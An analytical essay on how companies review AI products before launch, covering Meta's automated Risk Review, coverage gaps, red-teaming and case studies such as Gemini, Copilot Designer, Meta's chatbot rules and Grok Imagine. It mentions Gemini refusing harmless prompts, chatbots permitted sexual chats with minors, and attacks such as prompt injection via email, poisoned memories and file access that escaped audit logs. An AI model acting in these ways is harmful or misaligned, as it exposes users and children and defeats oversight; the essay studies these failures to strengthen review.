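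An exception can also outlast the reason for it. A reviewer might let the summariser launch without tests on calendar invitations because only 1% of customers will have it. A year later, every customer has it, the model behind it has changed twice, and the reviewer has moved to another job. Microsoft's stolen signing key similarly stayed valid for years because nobody retired it, although it wasn't an exception.

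Old exceptions make it harder to refuse new ones. A team that doesn't want to run a test can point to 40 products that launched without it, and a reviewer who insists will seem unfair. Eventually reviewers stop enforcing the requirement, though nobody decided to abolish it. Sometimes the requirement is a bad one, in which case the company should drop it openly.

An exception's end date needs to trigger a block, because if nothing happens when the date passes, the exception is permanent in practice. The release software could stop offering the feature to new customers on that date unless someone renews the exception, and each renewal could require approval from someone more senior than the previous approver.

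But checking expired exceptions also takes reviewers' time. If all 125 are reviewed again, that adds 2.5 submissions a week to the 50 that already arrive. If reviewers can handle 55 a week, the average time in review doubles to two working days. If they can handle only 51, they can no longer keep up, so the company under the most pressure to grant exceptions has the least capacity to review them again when they expire.

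## Letting AI carry out the review

When reviewers can barely keep up with new submissions, let alone expired exceptions, a company has a reason to give some of their work to AI. That work can range from copying a product's name onto a form to approving its launch, so readers need to know which tasks AI does, not just that a company has "automated" its reviews.

### Four degrees of automation

| What the AI does | With the fictional email summariser | What a mistake can lead to |
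|---|---|---|
| Fills in the form | Reads the design document and writes that the feature reads private mail | The reviewer starts from a wrong description |
| Points out risks | Warns that a stranger's email could contain a prompt injection | The reviewer overlooks a risk that the AI didn't mention |
| Recommends a decision | Advises the reviewer to approve the feature once links are out of the summaries | A busy reviewer accepts bad advice |
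| Approves the release | Records the approval, so the team can launch | Customers get a faulty feature that no reviewer has seen |

Microsoft's automatic routing, which directs teams to their requirements, stops short of recommending a decision.

Every later step relies on the form, so mistakes the AI makes when filling it in can carry through to them. If the AI leaves out that the summariser reads calendar invitations, a second AI that uses the form to look for risks is unlikely to mention them. The product team can correct the form, but people probably check a completed form less carefully than they would fill one in themselves.

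An AI that is only meant to recommend approvals can end up making the decisions. Suppose a reviewer receives 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day, one every seven minutes. If the last 500 were right, she may sign the next one without opening the test results. The company can check for this by occasionally sending her a recommendation it knows is wrong. If she accepts eight out of ten of these, her signature adds very little protection.

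If a release can reach customers before anyone outside the product team has looked at it, the AI is approving releases, whatever the company calls it.

### What US regulators require of Meta

Meta is the best-documented case, partly because it has a legal duty to review its products. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued an order against the company, then called Facebook. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke that order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules for 20 years.

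The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains those rules. Meta must carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information. The review must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. Meta must also record whether it approved the product, approved it on conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, for instance because the product is for minors or uses health data, Meta must write a fuller report that lists the known safeguards it decided not to use and explains why.

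People did almost all of these reviews until 2025, but the order's section on the privacy programme doesn't state that a person has to do them. It requires Meta to make a qualified employee responsible for the programme and to adjust the programme when more efficient methods become available. An automated review could therefore comply, as long as it really assesses the risks. Every two years, an independent assessor has to judge how effective the programme is, and can't rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

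Meta now reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, up from the 1,400 it reported earlier. If each review ends in a privacy decision, the list the assessor receives every quarter has about 5,400 entries. The list must arrive at least 21 days before a committee of Meta's board meets to discuss the programme. An assessor who received it on the last permitted day would have to read about 257 entries a day to finish before the meeting.

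These rules protect users' information, so the order gives Meta's safety reviews much less legal protection than its privacy reviews. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could pass even a flawless privacy review.

### From human reviewers to instant decisions

In February 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*. In March, Michel Protti, who runs the review programme, told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams".

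On 31 May, Allyn and Bond (2025) described the plan in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents. Meta intended to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements.

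Meta's old system required risk assessors to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new one, people would no longer review projects by default, but would still do so if a project involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback. NPR reported that the product teams would decide whether a project needed human review, so the people who have a launch date to meet would control that decision as well as the answers on the form.

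In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti wrote in a memo that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process and no longer needed as many roles in some areas, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). The memo did not include the number of jobs cut. The *New York Times* put it at more than 100, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reports that the people in this group either lost their jobs or moved to other ones.

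There is little evidence that AI replaced the 100 reviewers. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts of the memo mention automated processes but not AI, so they could be describing ordinary software that applies fixed rules. Radical Compliance also doesn't know how many people work on compliance at Meta, so the cut could be a tenth of them or half.

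In March 2026 Protti described a company-wide programme called Risk Review, which had grown out of the privacy review to cover safety and security as well. AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. It usually makes the first pass, and experts then check its accuracy. Protti wants manual work to be only a fallback.

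Later reports described problems at Meta, though none directly concerns Risk Review. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation from August 2026, reports that Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May and dropped plans for a second round of layoffs. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year. In June, hackers used a new AI customer-support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts.

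Incidents rose by 40%, but the number of changes that reached Meta's users also rose, by 36%. If the two figures cover the same period, incidents per change went up by only about 3%. Some incidents may also have come from Meta's internal platforms, where code changes rose by 220%. It's impossible to tell from these figures whether automated review made any difference, because Meta had more changes, fewer staff and new tools all at once.

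### Where the accounts disagree

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true if Meta decided against automating those reviews, or automated them only for minor releases, such as a new font in an app for teenagers, which is probably low-risk. But NPR also reported that AI would handle most approvals of critical changes to Meta's algorithms and of new safety features, and it is hard to see how all of those could be low-risk.

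Burleigh (2025) got a similar statement for the Fortune article *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, but Meta neither confirmed nor denied what the documents contained.

Accounts also differ on what the software does. According to CPO Magazine, Rob Sherman, who works on privacy and AI policy at Meta, wrote in June 2025 that the tool flags legal and policy requirements and isn't involved in decisions about risk. That would put it in the second row of the table above, while NPR's "instant decision" belongs in the last. Sherman may have been describing only one of several tools. The two sides may also be using "decision" differently. If software gives a team six requirements and the team launches after ticking all six, Meta can say the software only listed requirements, and a critic can say no reviewer approved the launch.

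According to the *New York Times*, AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later, while people still review products with high or new risks. This is the clearest description of the arrangement, and it means that AI approves some releases. Protti says experts double-check the AI's first pass, which could describe two very different safeguards. An expert might look at every release before launch, or only at a small sample afterwards.

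Users in the European Union may get different treatment. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data there. NPR linked this to EU laws such as the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content. The announcement didn't rule out staff in Ireland using AI, so European users don't necessarily get a human review.

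If people in Meta's Irish office review features for Europe, Meta can compare their decisions with its software's. When it launches the same feature in Ohio and in Belgium, software may have approved one version and people the other. Every feature that the Irish office changed or refused after the software had cleared it elsewhere would be worth examining, although some of the differences would come from European law.

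### What former employees objected to

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought automation could make reviews more efficient but expected their quality to suffer if Meta took it too far.

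Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. It describes privacy as a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams, which partly answers Krieger's point about incentives. But NPR reports that Meta also evaluates product teams on how fast they launch. A manager knows within days whether she launched on time, while a privacy fault may take two years to appear.

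A former executive who spoke anonymously argued that launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition creates higher risks. A human reviewer can provide that opposition by arguing with a product team, asking an awkward question in a meeting or telling her own manager that she is uneasy, whereas software that works from a questionnaire has only the team's answers.

Instant decisions also make it easier to get round the review. A team that gets an answer in three seconds rather than three weeks can change "teenagers" to "general audience" on its form and resubmit it to see whether the list of requirements gets shorter. A company could discourage this by keeping every version of the form and having a person review any release whose form shows a suspicious change.

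Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) make a broader case against AI review in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. They argue that AI only repeats patterns, so it can't find new risks, and that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve. The first claim is too strong, because a model asked for 50 ways to misuse a feature may well list one that no reviewer had thought of. The second is more convincing. Meta's internal rules once allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and an AI trained on approvals under those rules could treat similar products as acceptable.

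### Testing the case for automation

Automating reviews makes sense if most releases are routine, the company can write down its rules, software applies those rules more consistently than people do, and automation gives experts more time for the hard cases.

Most releases are very likely routine, since Meta reviews changes to data practices as well as new products, but that doesn't mean 90% of them are. Someone also has to identify the routine releases before any review, and a questionnaire can misclassify them. Even if 90% of releases are routine, they could still account for a large part of the total harm because there are so many of them.

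Some rules are easy to write down, such as Meta's example of deleting a user's data within a certain time of her request. Software can check this by looking at whether the data is still there. Meta has hundreds of reusable requirements of this kind and runs continuous checks on the technical solutions that satisfy them. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that applies privacy controls at the point where software accesses data. A control like this can be better than a review because it keeps working after the review is over.

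Other questions are harder to reduce to rules. One question under the FTC's order is whether users get sufficient notice, and two sensible lawyers could disagree about a particular pop-up. Nobody can write a complete rule for whether teenagers will use a feature to humiliate each other. Meta sends products that its requirements don't cover, including some AI products, to senior experts, and then turns their decisions into new requirements. This is sensible, but it works only if a person or a system notices that a product is new, and a chatbot with a memory might look like an ordinary chatbot on the form.

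The premise about consistency is true of software that follows fixed rules, but language models are less predictable and may give different answers when a team describes the same feature in different words. Consistency also helps only if the decisions are right. Protti claimed in his memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", but neither the published parts of the memo nor his 2026 article includes an error rate.

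Automating routine reviews leaves more time for each hard case only if the company keeps enough of its experts. Suppose a company has 100 experts who each spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews. They do 18,000 routine reviews at five hours each and 2,000 hard ones at 30 hours each, which uses all 150,000 hours. Automating the routine reviews saves 90,000 hours. If the company keeps all its experts, each hard case can get 75 hours. If it lays off 60 of them, each hard case still gets 30 hours, and nobody has time to audit the software. Meta has announced that its experts can now concentrate on complex work, and it has cut more than 100 risk jobs. Outsiders don't know how many experts it had, so they can't tell whether hard cases now get more attention.

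Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. That is hard to dispute at 1,800 reviews a month, when the alternative to an automated review may be a rushed one by a tired person. Harbath added that people need to check the AI systems.

### Ninety bad releases a year

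The same fictional company now has software approve all 18,000 of its routine releases. If 0.5% of the approvals are wrong, 90 bad releases reach customers in a year. These figures are invented, but the scale is similar to that of Meta, which does about 1,800 reviews a month, or 21,600 a year.

The 90 faults a year that the software lets through should be compared with the number human reviewers would have let through. If hurried reviewers wrongly approved 1% of the same releases, they would let through 180 faults, and the software would prevent 90 a year. If they wrongly approved only 0.2%, they would let through 36, and the software would add 54. A company that doesn't know its reviewers' error rate before automation can't tell whether automation made its products safer.

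How serious the mistakes are also matters. People might approve 180 releases with confusing privacy notices, while the software approves 89 of those and one that exposes children's locations to strangers. The software would look twice as good if the company only counted mistakes.

### How one missing rule can pass every release of a kind

Errors are correlated when one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose the fictional company has no rule about features that guess a user's mood from her voice. Over a year, teams submit 60 such features, all of which should have had extra safeguards. The software checks each against the existing rules, finds no violations, and approves all 60.

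Now suppose 30 people review the same 60 features, two each, and each reviewer has only a 10% chance of realising there is a problem. On average they would still approve 54 of the 60, so they aren't much better at stopping bad releases. But there is about a 96% chance that at least one of them objects. That reviewer may mention it to colleagues or ask her manager whether there should be a rule, and the company can then re-examine the other features.

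The average number of bad releases let through each year doesn't show this difference. Thirty reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated might let through about 90 a year, and seldom fewer than 70 or more than 110. Software with the same long-run average might let through almost none for nine years, then 900 in the tenth, when a new kind of product arrives that its rules don't cover.

Human errors aren't entirely independent either. Reviewers who took the same course and use the same checklist will miss some of the same things, and if none of the 30 has heard of voice analysis, all 60 features will probably pass. Software is also much easier to correct. Once the company has written the missing rule, it can recheck every release it has ever approved, perhaps overnight, whereas 30 people would need months to recheck 18,000 decisions.

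A second AI check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each check misses 5% of bad releases. Out of 1,000 bad releases, two independent checks would both miss two or three. Two copies of one model with the same instructions could both miss nearly 50, about as many as one copy alone. The company can reduce the overlap by using different models, giving them different instructions, or showing one the product and the other only the form.

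An audit can have the same weakness. If the auditor checks only whether the software applied the rules correctly, she will pass all 60 voice features, because the software did apply them correctly. She has to review the product from scratch and ask what could go wrong with it.

### How well AI does against people

Meta stated in November 2026 that its newer AI systems for content moderation made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that broke its rules, and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the move to these systems had been "a mess" and that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English.

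Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose people make 50 mistakes per 1,000 posts in every language, and nine posts in ten are in English. If AI makes 40 mistakes per 1,000 posts in English and 75 in other languages, it averages 43.5, or 13% fewer than people. Users who write in other languages would still see 50% more mistakes than before. These error rates are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from Meta's percentage.

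Content review and product review at Meta are easy to confuse because a figure of 90% comes up in both. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is about people who judge posts, while NPR's 90% refers to assessments of Meta's own products. A moderator compares a finished post with a written policy, and whoever wrote the post can appeal. A product reviewer has to predict what millions of people will do with something that doesn't exist yet, and the people it may harm don't know that a review is taking place.

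Companies use AI judges on shared test platforms, but tests of these judges are only indirect evidence of how well AI can review a product, because the judges grade one answer at a time. A good judge could flag a harmful answer about medicines and still not flag that a homework app was answering questions about medicines.

A company could test an AI reviewer by giving it 300 old releases, some of which later turned out to be harmful, and comparing its decisions with those of experts who don't know the outcomes. Two experts should review each release separately to show how often experts disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the releases, the AI can't agree with both of them on those. The company would have to leave out well-known failures, since the AI's training data may include news coverage of them. It also shouldn't score the AI by how often it matches the original approvals, because this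 would reward repeating the company's mistakes.

### What Meta would have to publish

The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asks Meta for more data, published findings and independent oversight as AI takes over moderation. The Board, which Meta created to rule on disputed posts, thinks the change is promising but risky. The same requests would make sense for Risk Review. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want companies to publish their risk assessments, which would let outsiders challenge individual decisions. But with over 20,000 assessments a year, a few totals would do more to show whether automated review works.

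| Figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Releases that launched before anyone outside the product team had looked at them, by subject | Whether Meta automates only low-risk decisions, and whether they include AI safety and youth risk |
| Share of automated approvals that experts reverse when they review a random sample afresh | How often the AI is wrong |
| The same share for approvals by people | Whether the AI is better or worse than the reviewers it replaced |
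| The largest group of wrong approvals with a single cause | How correlated the errors are |
| Expert hours per high-risk review, before and after the job cuts | Whether experts really have more time for hard cases |

Meta may already have some of these figures, since it says that it audits automated decisions. None of them would reveal an unreleased product.

Measuring the error rates well would take a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% error rate and a 1% one, experts would need to re-examine about 4,700 approvals by AI and another 4,700 by people. At two hours each, that would take nearly 19,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 or 13 specialists. Meta does enough reviews to make this possible, but a company with 2,500 releases a year would need almost four years just to collect the cases.

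## What review misses, and how a company can find out

An error rate for approvals, whether by people or by software, describes only the releases that went through review. A company also needs to know its coverage, which is the share of releases that were reviewed and the share of possible harms that each review checked for. Low coverage makes missed problems more likely, but high coverage doesn't rule them out, because reviewers can examine a release thoroughly and still wrongly approve it.

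### What belongs in the denominator

Most of the difficulty in measuring review coverage is in getting the denominator right. Suppose the fictional company released 2,500 AI products and features last year, and its teams submitted 2,375 of them for review. If reviewers finished all 2,375, the company could report that it reviewed 100% of submissions, although it reviewed 95% of releases. It could also report 100% if teams had submitted only 500, because a release that nobody submits is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

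To find the larger number, the company needs a source that doesn't depend on product teams filling in a form. Its records of calls to the shared model are a good source, because they include every application that uses the model. If an auditor picks 100 applications at random from those records and finds 95 of them in the inventory, the inventory is probably about 95% complete for that model. The records don't cover applications that use another supplier's model, so the auditor would have to check those separately.

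The definition of coverage also includes the ways each release could cause harm. With 20 kinds of harm and 2,500 releases, there are 50,000 combinations, so a company that tests every release for eight kinds of harm has covered only 40% of them. Many combinations are irrelevant. For example, a summariser that only writes text can't produce a violent picture. The company should leave those combinations out of the total, but a team that leaves out too many will make its coverage look better than it is. The total also can't include harms that nobody has thought of.

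Counting each release equally can be misleading too. If reviewers examine 99 features with 10,000 users each and skip one with 100 million, they have covered 99% of the releases and about 1% of the users.

### One red-team operation for every 25 reviews

Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, and its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, though this ratio doesn't measure the share of Microsoft's products that the red team attacked.

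The two periods overlap by only six months. The red team ran 1.5 times as many operations in 2025 as in 2024, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would have run about 122 in the twelve months the reviews cover.

Red-team operations also don't correspond one-to-one with reviews. One operation can cover several products, and the red team may attack the same model several times, as it did with Phi-3. A review might cover one small feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, while an operation against all of Copilot could test dozens of separately reviewed features.

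Product teams, the central test platform and outside experts also test Microsoft's products, so a release the red team never tested may still have been through thousands of automated attacks.

Finally, the red team chooses products that could do a lot of harm. If each of the 100 operations had been on a different one of the roughly 450 Sensitive Use cases, the team would have attacked 22% of those cases and no other products. The ratio still suggests that most releases reached customers without a dedicated attack by the central red team, which is unsurprising for a team of that size.

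### Five gaps

A harmful release can get past review in at least five ways.

| Gap | How it could happen to the fictional email summariser |
|---|---|
| The team never submits it | An engineer switches it on for some customers and calls it an experiment |
| Triage puts it in too low a tier | The form describes private emails as "documents" |
| Testers look for the wrong harm | They check for offensive language but not for prompt injection |
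| It changes after approval | A new model replaces the one that reviewers tested |
| Reviewers wrongly approve it | They see that four of 50 attacks succeeded and accept the result |

The gaps need different remedies. Hiring more red teamers doesn't help with a release that nobody submitted for review, and a better questionnaire doesn't help when the product changes six months after its team filled in the answers.

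The first four gaps reduce coverage. In an invented example, suppose the company's inventory lists 95% of its 2,500 releases, triage puts 90% in a high enough tier, testers check 80% for the relevant harm, and 85% haven't changed since their review.

| Step | Share that passes | Releases still covered |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists the release | 95% | 2,375 |
| Triage puts it in a high enough tier | 90% | 2,138 |
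| Testers check for the relevant harm | 80% | 1,710 |
| It hasn't changed since the review | 85% | 1,454 |

If the four are independent, coverage is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 58%. More than 1,000 releases would then have at least one gap, even though each figure looks respectable on its own.

The 58% figure rests on a strong assumption, that failures at each step are independent. If the same releases fail at every step, so that every unlisted release is also in the wrong tier, badly tested and out of date, coverage is 80%, the lowest of the four figures. If no release fails at more than one step, coverage is 50%. Actual coverage is probably above 58%, because a team that forgets to list its product is also likely to forget to report a change. That isn't very reassuring, because it means the uncovered releases are concentrated in the least careful teams.

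The company can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on the releases that passed the one before. For example, it might find that 90% of the *listed* releases are in a high enough tier. Multiplying the figures for all the steps then gives the exact share of releases that pass every step.

By the same calculation, testing 90% of releases for the relevant harm would raise coverage from 58% to 65%, while listing every release would raise it only to 61%. But the unlisted 5% of releases could be more dangerous than the rest, because nobody is monitoring them.

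Reviewers also wrongly approve some releases. If they catch nine out of ten serious faults in the releases they review, and faults are equally common in unreviewed releases, the company catches about 52% of its serious faults before launch.

### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google added image generation of people to its Gemini app. Users soon posted results including Black US Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

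In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the mistakes of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. It also wanted a request for football players to produce a range of people. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

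Google seems to have tested for the wrong harm. It had prepared for the failures it knew about, and one of its safeguards caused a new one. Fifty prompts with historical settings would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. However, Raghavan doesn't describe the tests, so somebody may have seen such pictures before launch and thought they were acceptable.

Raghavan also says that "over time" the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. If this happened after the launch review, it is an example of a product changing after approval, but he may mean that it happened during development.

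Google paused the feature that generated pictures of people and promised to test it extensively before switching it back on. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". His remedies included better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming, so he evidently thought that both the model and the review had failed.

### An engineer's complaints about Copilot Designer

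Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to get the company to deal with problems in Copilot Designer, an image generator derived from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that his main concern was that the tool added harmful content to innocent requests. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexually objectified woman.

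Jones said Microsoft first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did. In December 2023 he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw the product until it was safer.

It is unclear which gap this case belongs to. Testers may have concentrated on hostile prompts and tried too few ordinary ones, and so tested for the wrong harm. Or reviewers may have seen such pictures and approved the tool anyway. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* describes Jones as a red-teamer assigned to test this technology. If so, testing did find the problem, and the company mishandled the result.

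Jones thought the core problem was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the resulting problems. If he was right, DALL-E 3 is another example of a model that is safer in one product than in another, and a review of it inside ChatGPT would not have revealed the difference from Copilot Designer.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's work and had recommended its internal reporting channels. Within days of his letter, it blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also began refusing requests for pictures of children playing assassins with assault rifles, but it still produced pictures of violent car crashes and pictures that used Disney characters. Blocking the phrases in a complaint is quick but does little about other phrases with the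 same effect, so a reviewer needs to test the fix with prompts that weren't in the complaint.

### Meta's chatbot rules on minors

In August 2025 Reuters' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots could write. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

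This is the clearest of the cases, because the approval is on record and Meta now calls the passages wrong. The fault was in the rules rather than in a single product, so a tester following them would have been right to pass a chatbot that flirted with a 13-year-old. Every chatbot Meta built to the same rules could have had the same fault, even if all of them had been reviewed. A company therefore needs to review its rules as carefully as its riskiest products, and it would help to have someone who didn't write them read the examples.

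Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If Meta's other policies did prohibit such conversations, the approvers had signed a document that contradicted those policies.

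Reviewers may also find a danger and be overruled. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents filed in a lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and made public in January 2026. According to the filing, safety staff warned that Meta's AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to them anyway. If so, better testing would have made no difference, because the reviewers had already found the danger. Stone denied the claims and said that the state had relied on selective information, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

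In August 2026 a judge in the case fined Meta $567 million and ordered new safety measures for children in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The case was mainly about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, so the fine doesn't settle who was right about the chatbots.

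### Grok Imagine's late assessment

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image generator for its chatbot Grok. By early 2026 there were reports that people had used Grok to make millions of sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. Many showed women and children. In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, had broken Canadian law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

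Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* reports that somebody had assessed the privacy risks of Grok's previous image model, but nobody assessed those of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after launch. The case therefore best fits the description of a product that changed after its assessment. A company that counts every new model as a separate release would instead say that the team never submitted it.

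An earlier assessment might not have helped, because the March one "did not accurately reflect" the risks, even though the deepfakes were already notorious. The March assessment covered only privacy, and the regulator's findings don't rule out that xAI tested the tool in other ways. But any such tests missed a problem that was easy to find, since AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* reports that simple requests were enough and users didn't need to get around any safeguards.

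The companies added safeguards and began to find and remove the pictures. They also promised the regulator quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully solved the problem. But they rejected the regulator's recommendation to suspend the image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. CBS News asked xAI about its own findings on Grok and received the reply "Legacy media lies," which seemed to be automatic.

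### Cases that outsiders can't assign

It is harder to tell why review did not catch another fault from early 2026, which exposed confidential emails to Copilot Chat. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January. If the faulty code was there at launch, either nobody tested the Sent Items and Drafts folders or reviewers overlooked the result. If an update introduced it later, the product changed after approval. Microsoft could quickly find out which happened from its own records, and the answer would determine whether it should improve its tests or its rules for updates.

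None of these cases is clearly a triage failure, but that doesn't show that triage works well. Companies seldom publish a particular product's tier, so outsiders can't tell when it is wrong. The best-known example of a release that skipped review altogether is the test of GPT-4 in India.

The public cases are also unrepresentative because most of them involve something a journalist can show to readers. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier spreads around the world in a day, but a hospital summariser that leaves out one drug allergy in 5,000 could do more harm without anyone noticing a pattern.

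### How companies find escapes

A company's own monitoring is usually the fastest way to find a fault after launch. Google monitors usage logs, user feedback, social media and reports from trusted partners. Microsoft has built a system that searches Microsoft 365 Copilot's logs for prompt injection, poisoned memories, and attempts to wear down the safeguards over several messages. The system can also search old logs, so when Microsoft learns of a new attack, it can check whether anyone has already used it.

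Monitoring can find only what the logs record. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, Microsoft's central record of what users and administrators do. A separate logging platform had captured the activity. Microsoft analysed over 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer, and fixed it. That finding would have meant little without the second record. Reviewers could check for this kind of flaw before launch by having the product open 100 files and counting the entries in the log.

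User reports cost little to collect and are good for finding faults that annoy people, such as an assistant that reads confidential mail. They work much less well when the user wants the harmful result. Somebody who asks Grok to undress a classmate won't complain when it works, and the classmate may not have an account. A company should therefore let people who don't use a product report harm from it. Users also can't report faults they can't see, such as the missing allergy.

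Outside researchers bring skills and suspicions that a company's staff may lack, and they don't have to meet a launch date. But they tend to choose famous products, such as Gemini, which thousands of people have tried to break. Perhaps nobody outside the company will ever test a less known product, such as a tool that sorts insurance claims.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a company already knew about a problem, which no outside test could. But speaking up may end their careers, so a company that depends on them will hear about few problems, and late. Microsoft's updated whistleblower policy should help if employees trust it. One way to judge that is to measure how long an employee's report takes to reach someone who can withdraw the product. Jones's report had not reached such a person after three months.

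All these methods find faults where somebody happened to look, so they can't show how many remain. To estimate that number, a company needs to pick approved releases at random and have experts review each one from scratch, without seeing the original verdict. This random re-review goes further than auditing low-tier releases, which checks only whether each one is in the right tier.

Suppose the fictional company re-reviews 200 of its 2,500 releases and finds that six should not have launched. Its best estimate is that 3% of approvals were wrong, but the true figure could easily be from 1% to 6%, or between about 28 and 160 releases. At 30 hours each, the re-reviews would take 6,000 hours, a fifth of the specialists' time. That is a lot of time for a rough estimate, but finding the six releases would also be worthwhile. The company could re-review fewer releases by taking most of the sample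 from its riskier tiers, as long as it corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

### Why a rise in reports can be good news

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft also wrote incident response playbooks for 13 topics, so that its security, product and legal staff follow the same steps, and it rehearses the playbooks in exercises.

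Most of the 11,000 submissions were not escapes. Only about one in 18 became a full case, and many of those cases turned out not to be faults. In Microsoft's breakdown of cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7.4% were not safety harms, and investigators could not reproduce another 4.5%. If the breakdown covers just over 600 cases, roughly 360 remain, of which about 130 involved disclosure of information and about 80 were harms that came from the AI itself. Dividing 360 by the 2,500 reviews would not give an escape rate, because many of the faults were probably in products that launched before the reviews began.

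Even a well-defined count of known faults is hard to interpret when it rises. Suppose a company's products contain 100 harmful faults in one year, and it learns about 30% of them. The next year, better reviews reduce the number of faults to 80, and better monitoring lets the company learn about 60% of them. Its count rises from 30 to 48, although its customers face fewer faults. A company that closed its reporting channel could see its count fall while the number of faults increased.

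Reports can also rise because a product has more users, because a company pays a bigger reward for finding flaws, or because researchers have learned a new technique. Microsoft received more reports of prompt injection through audio, images and QR codes in 2025, which it attributes partly to experiments by researchers and partly to models that can now read these formats.

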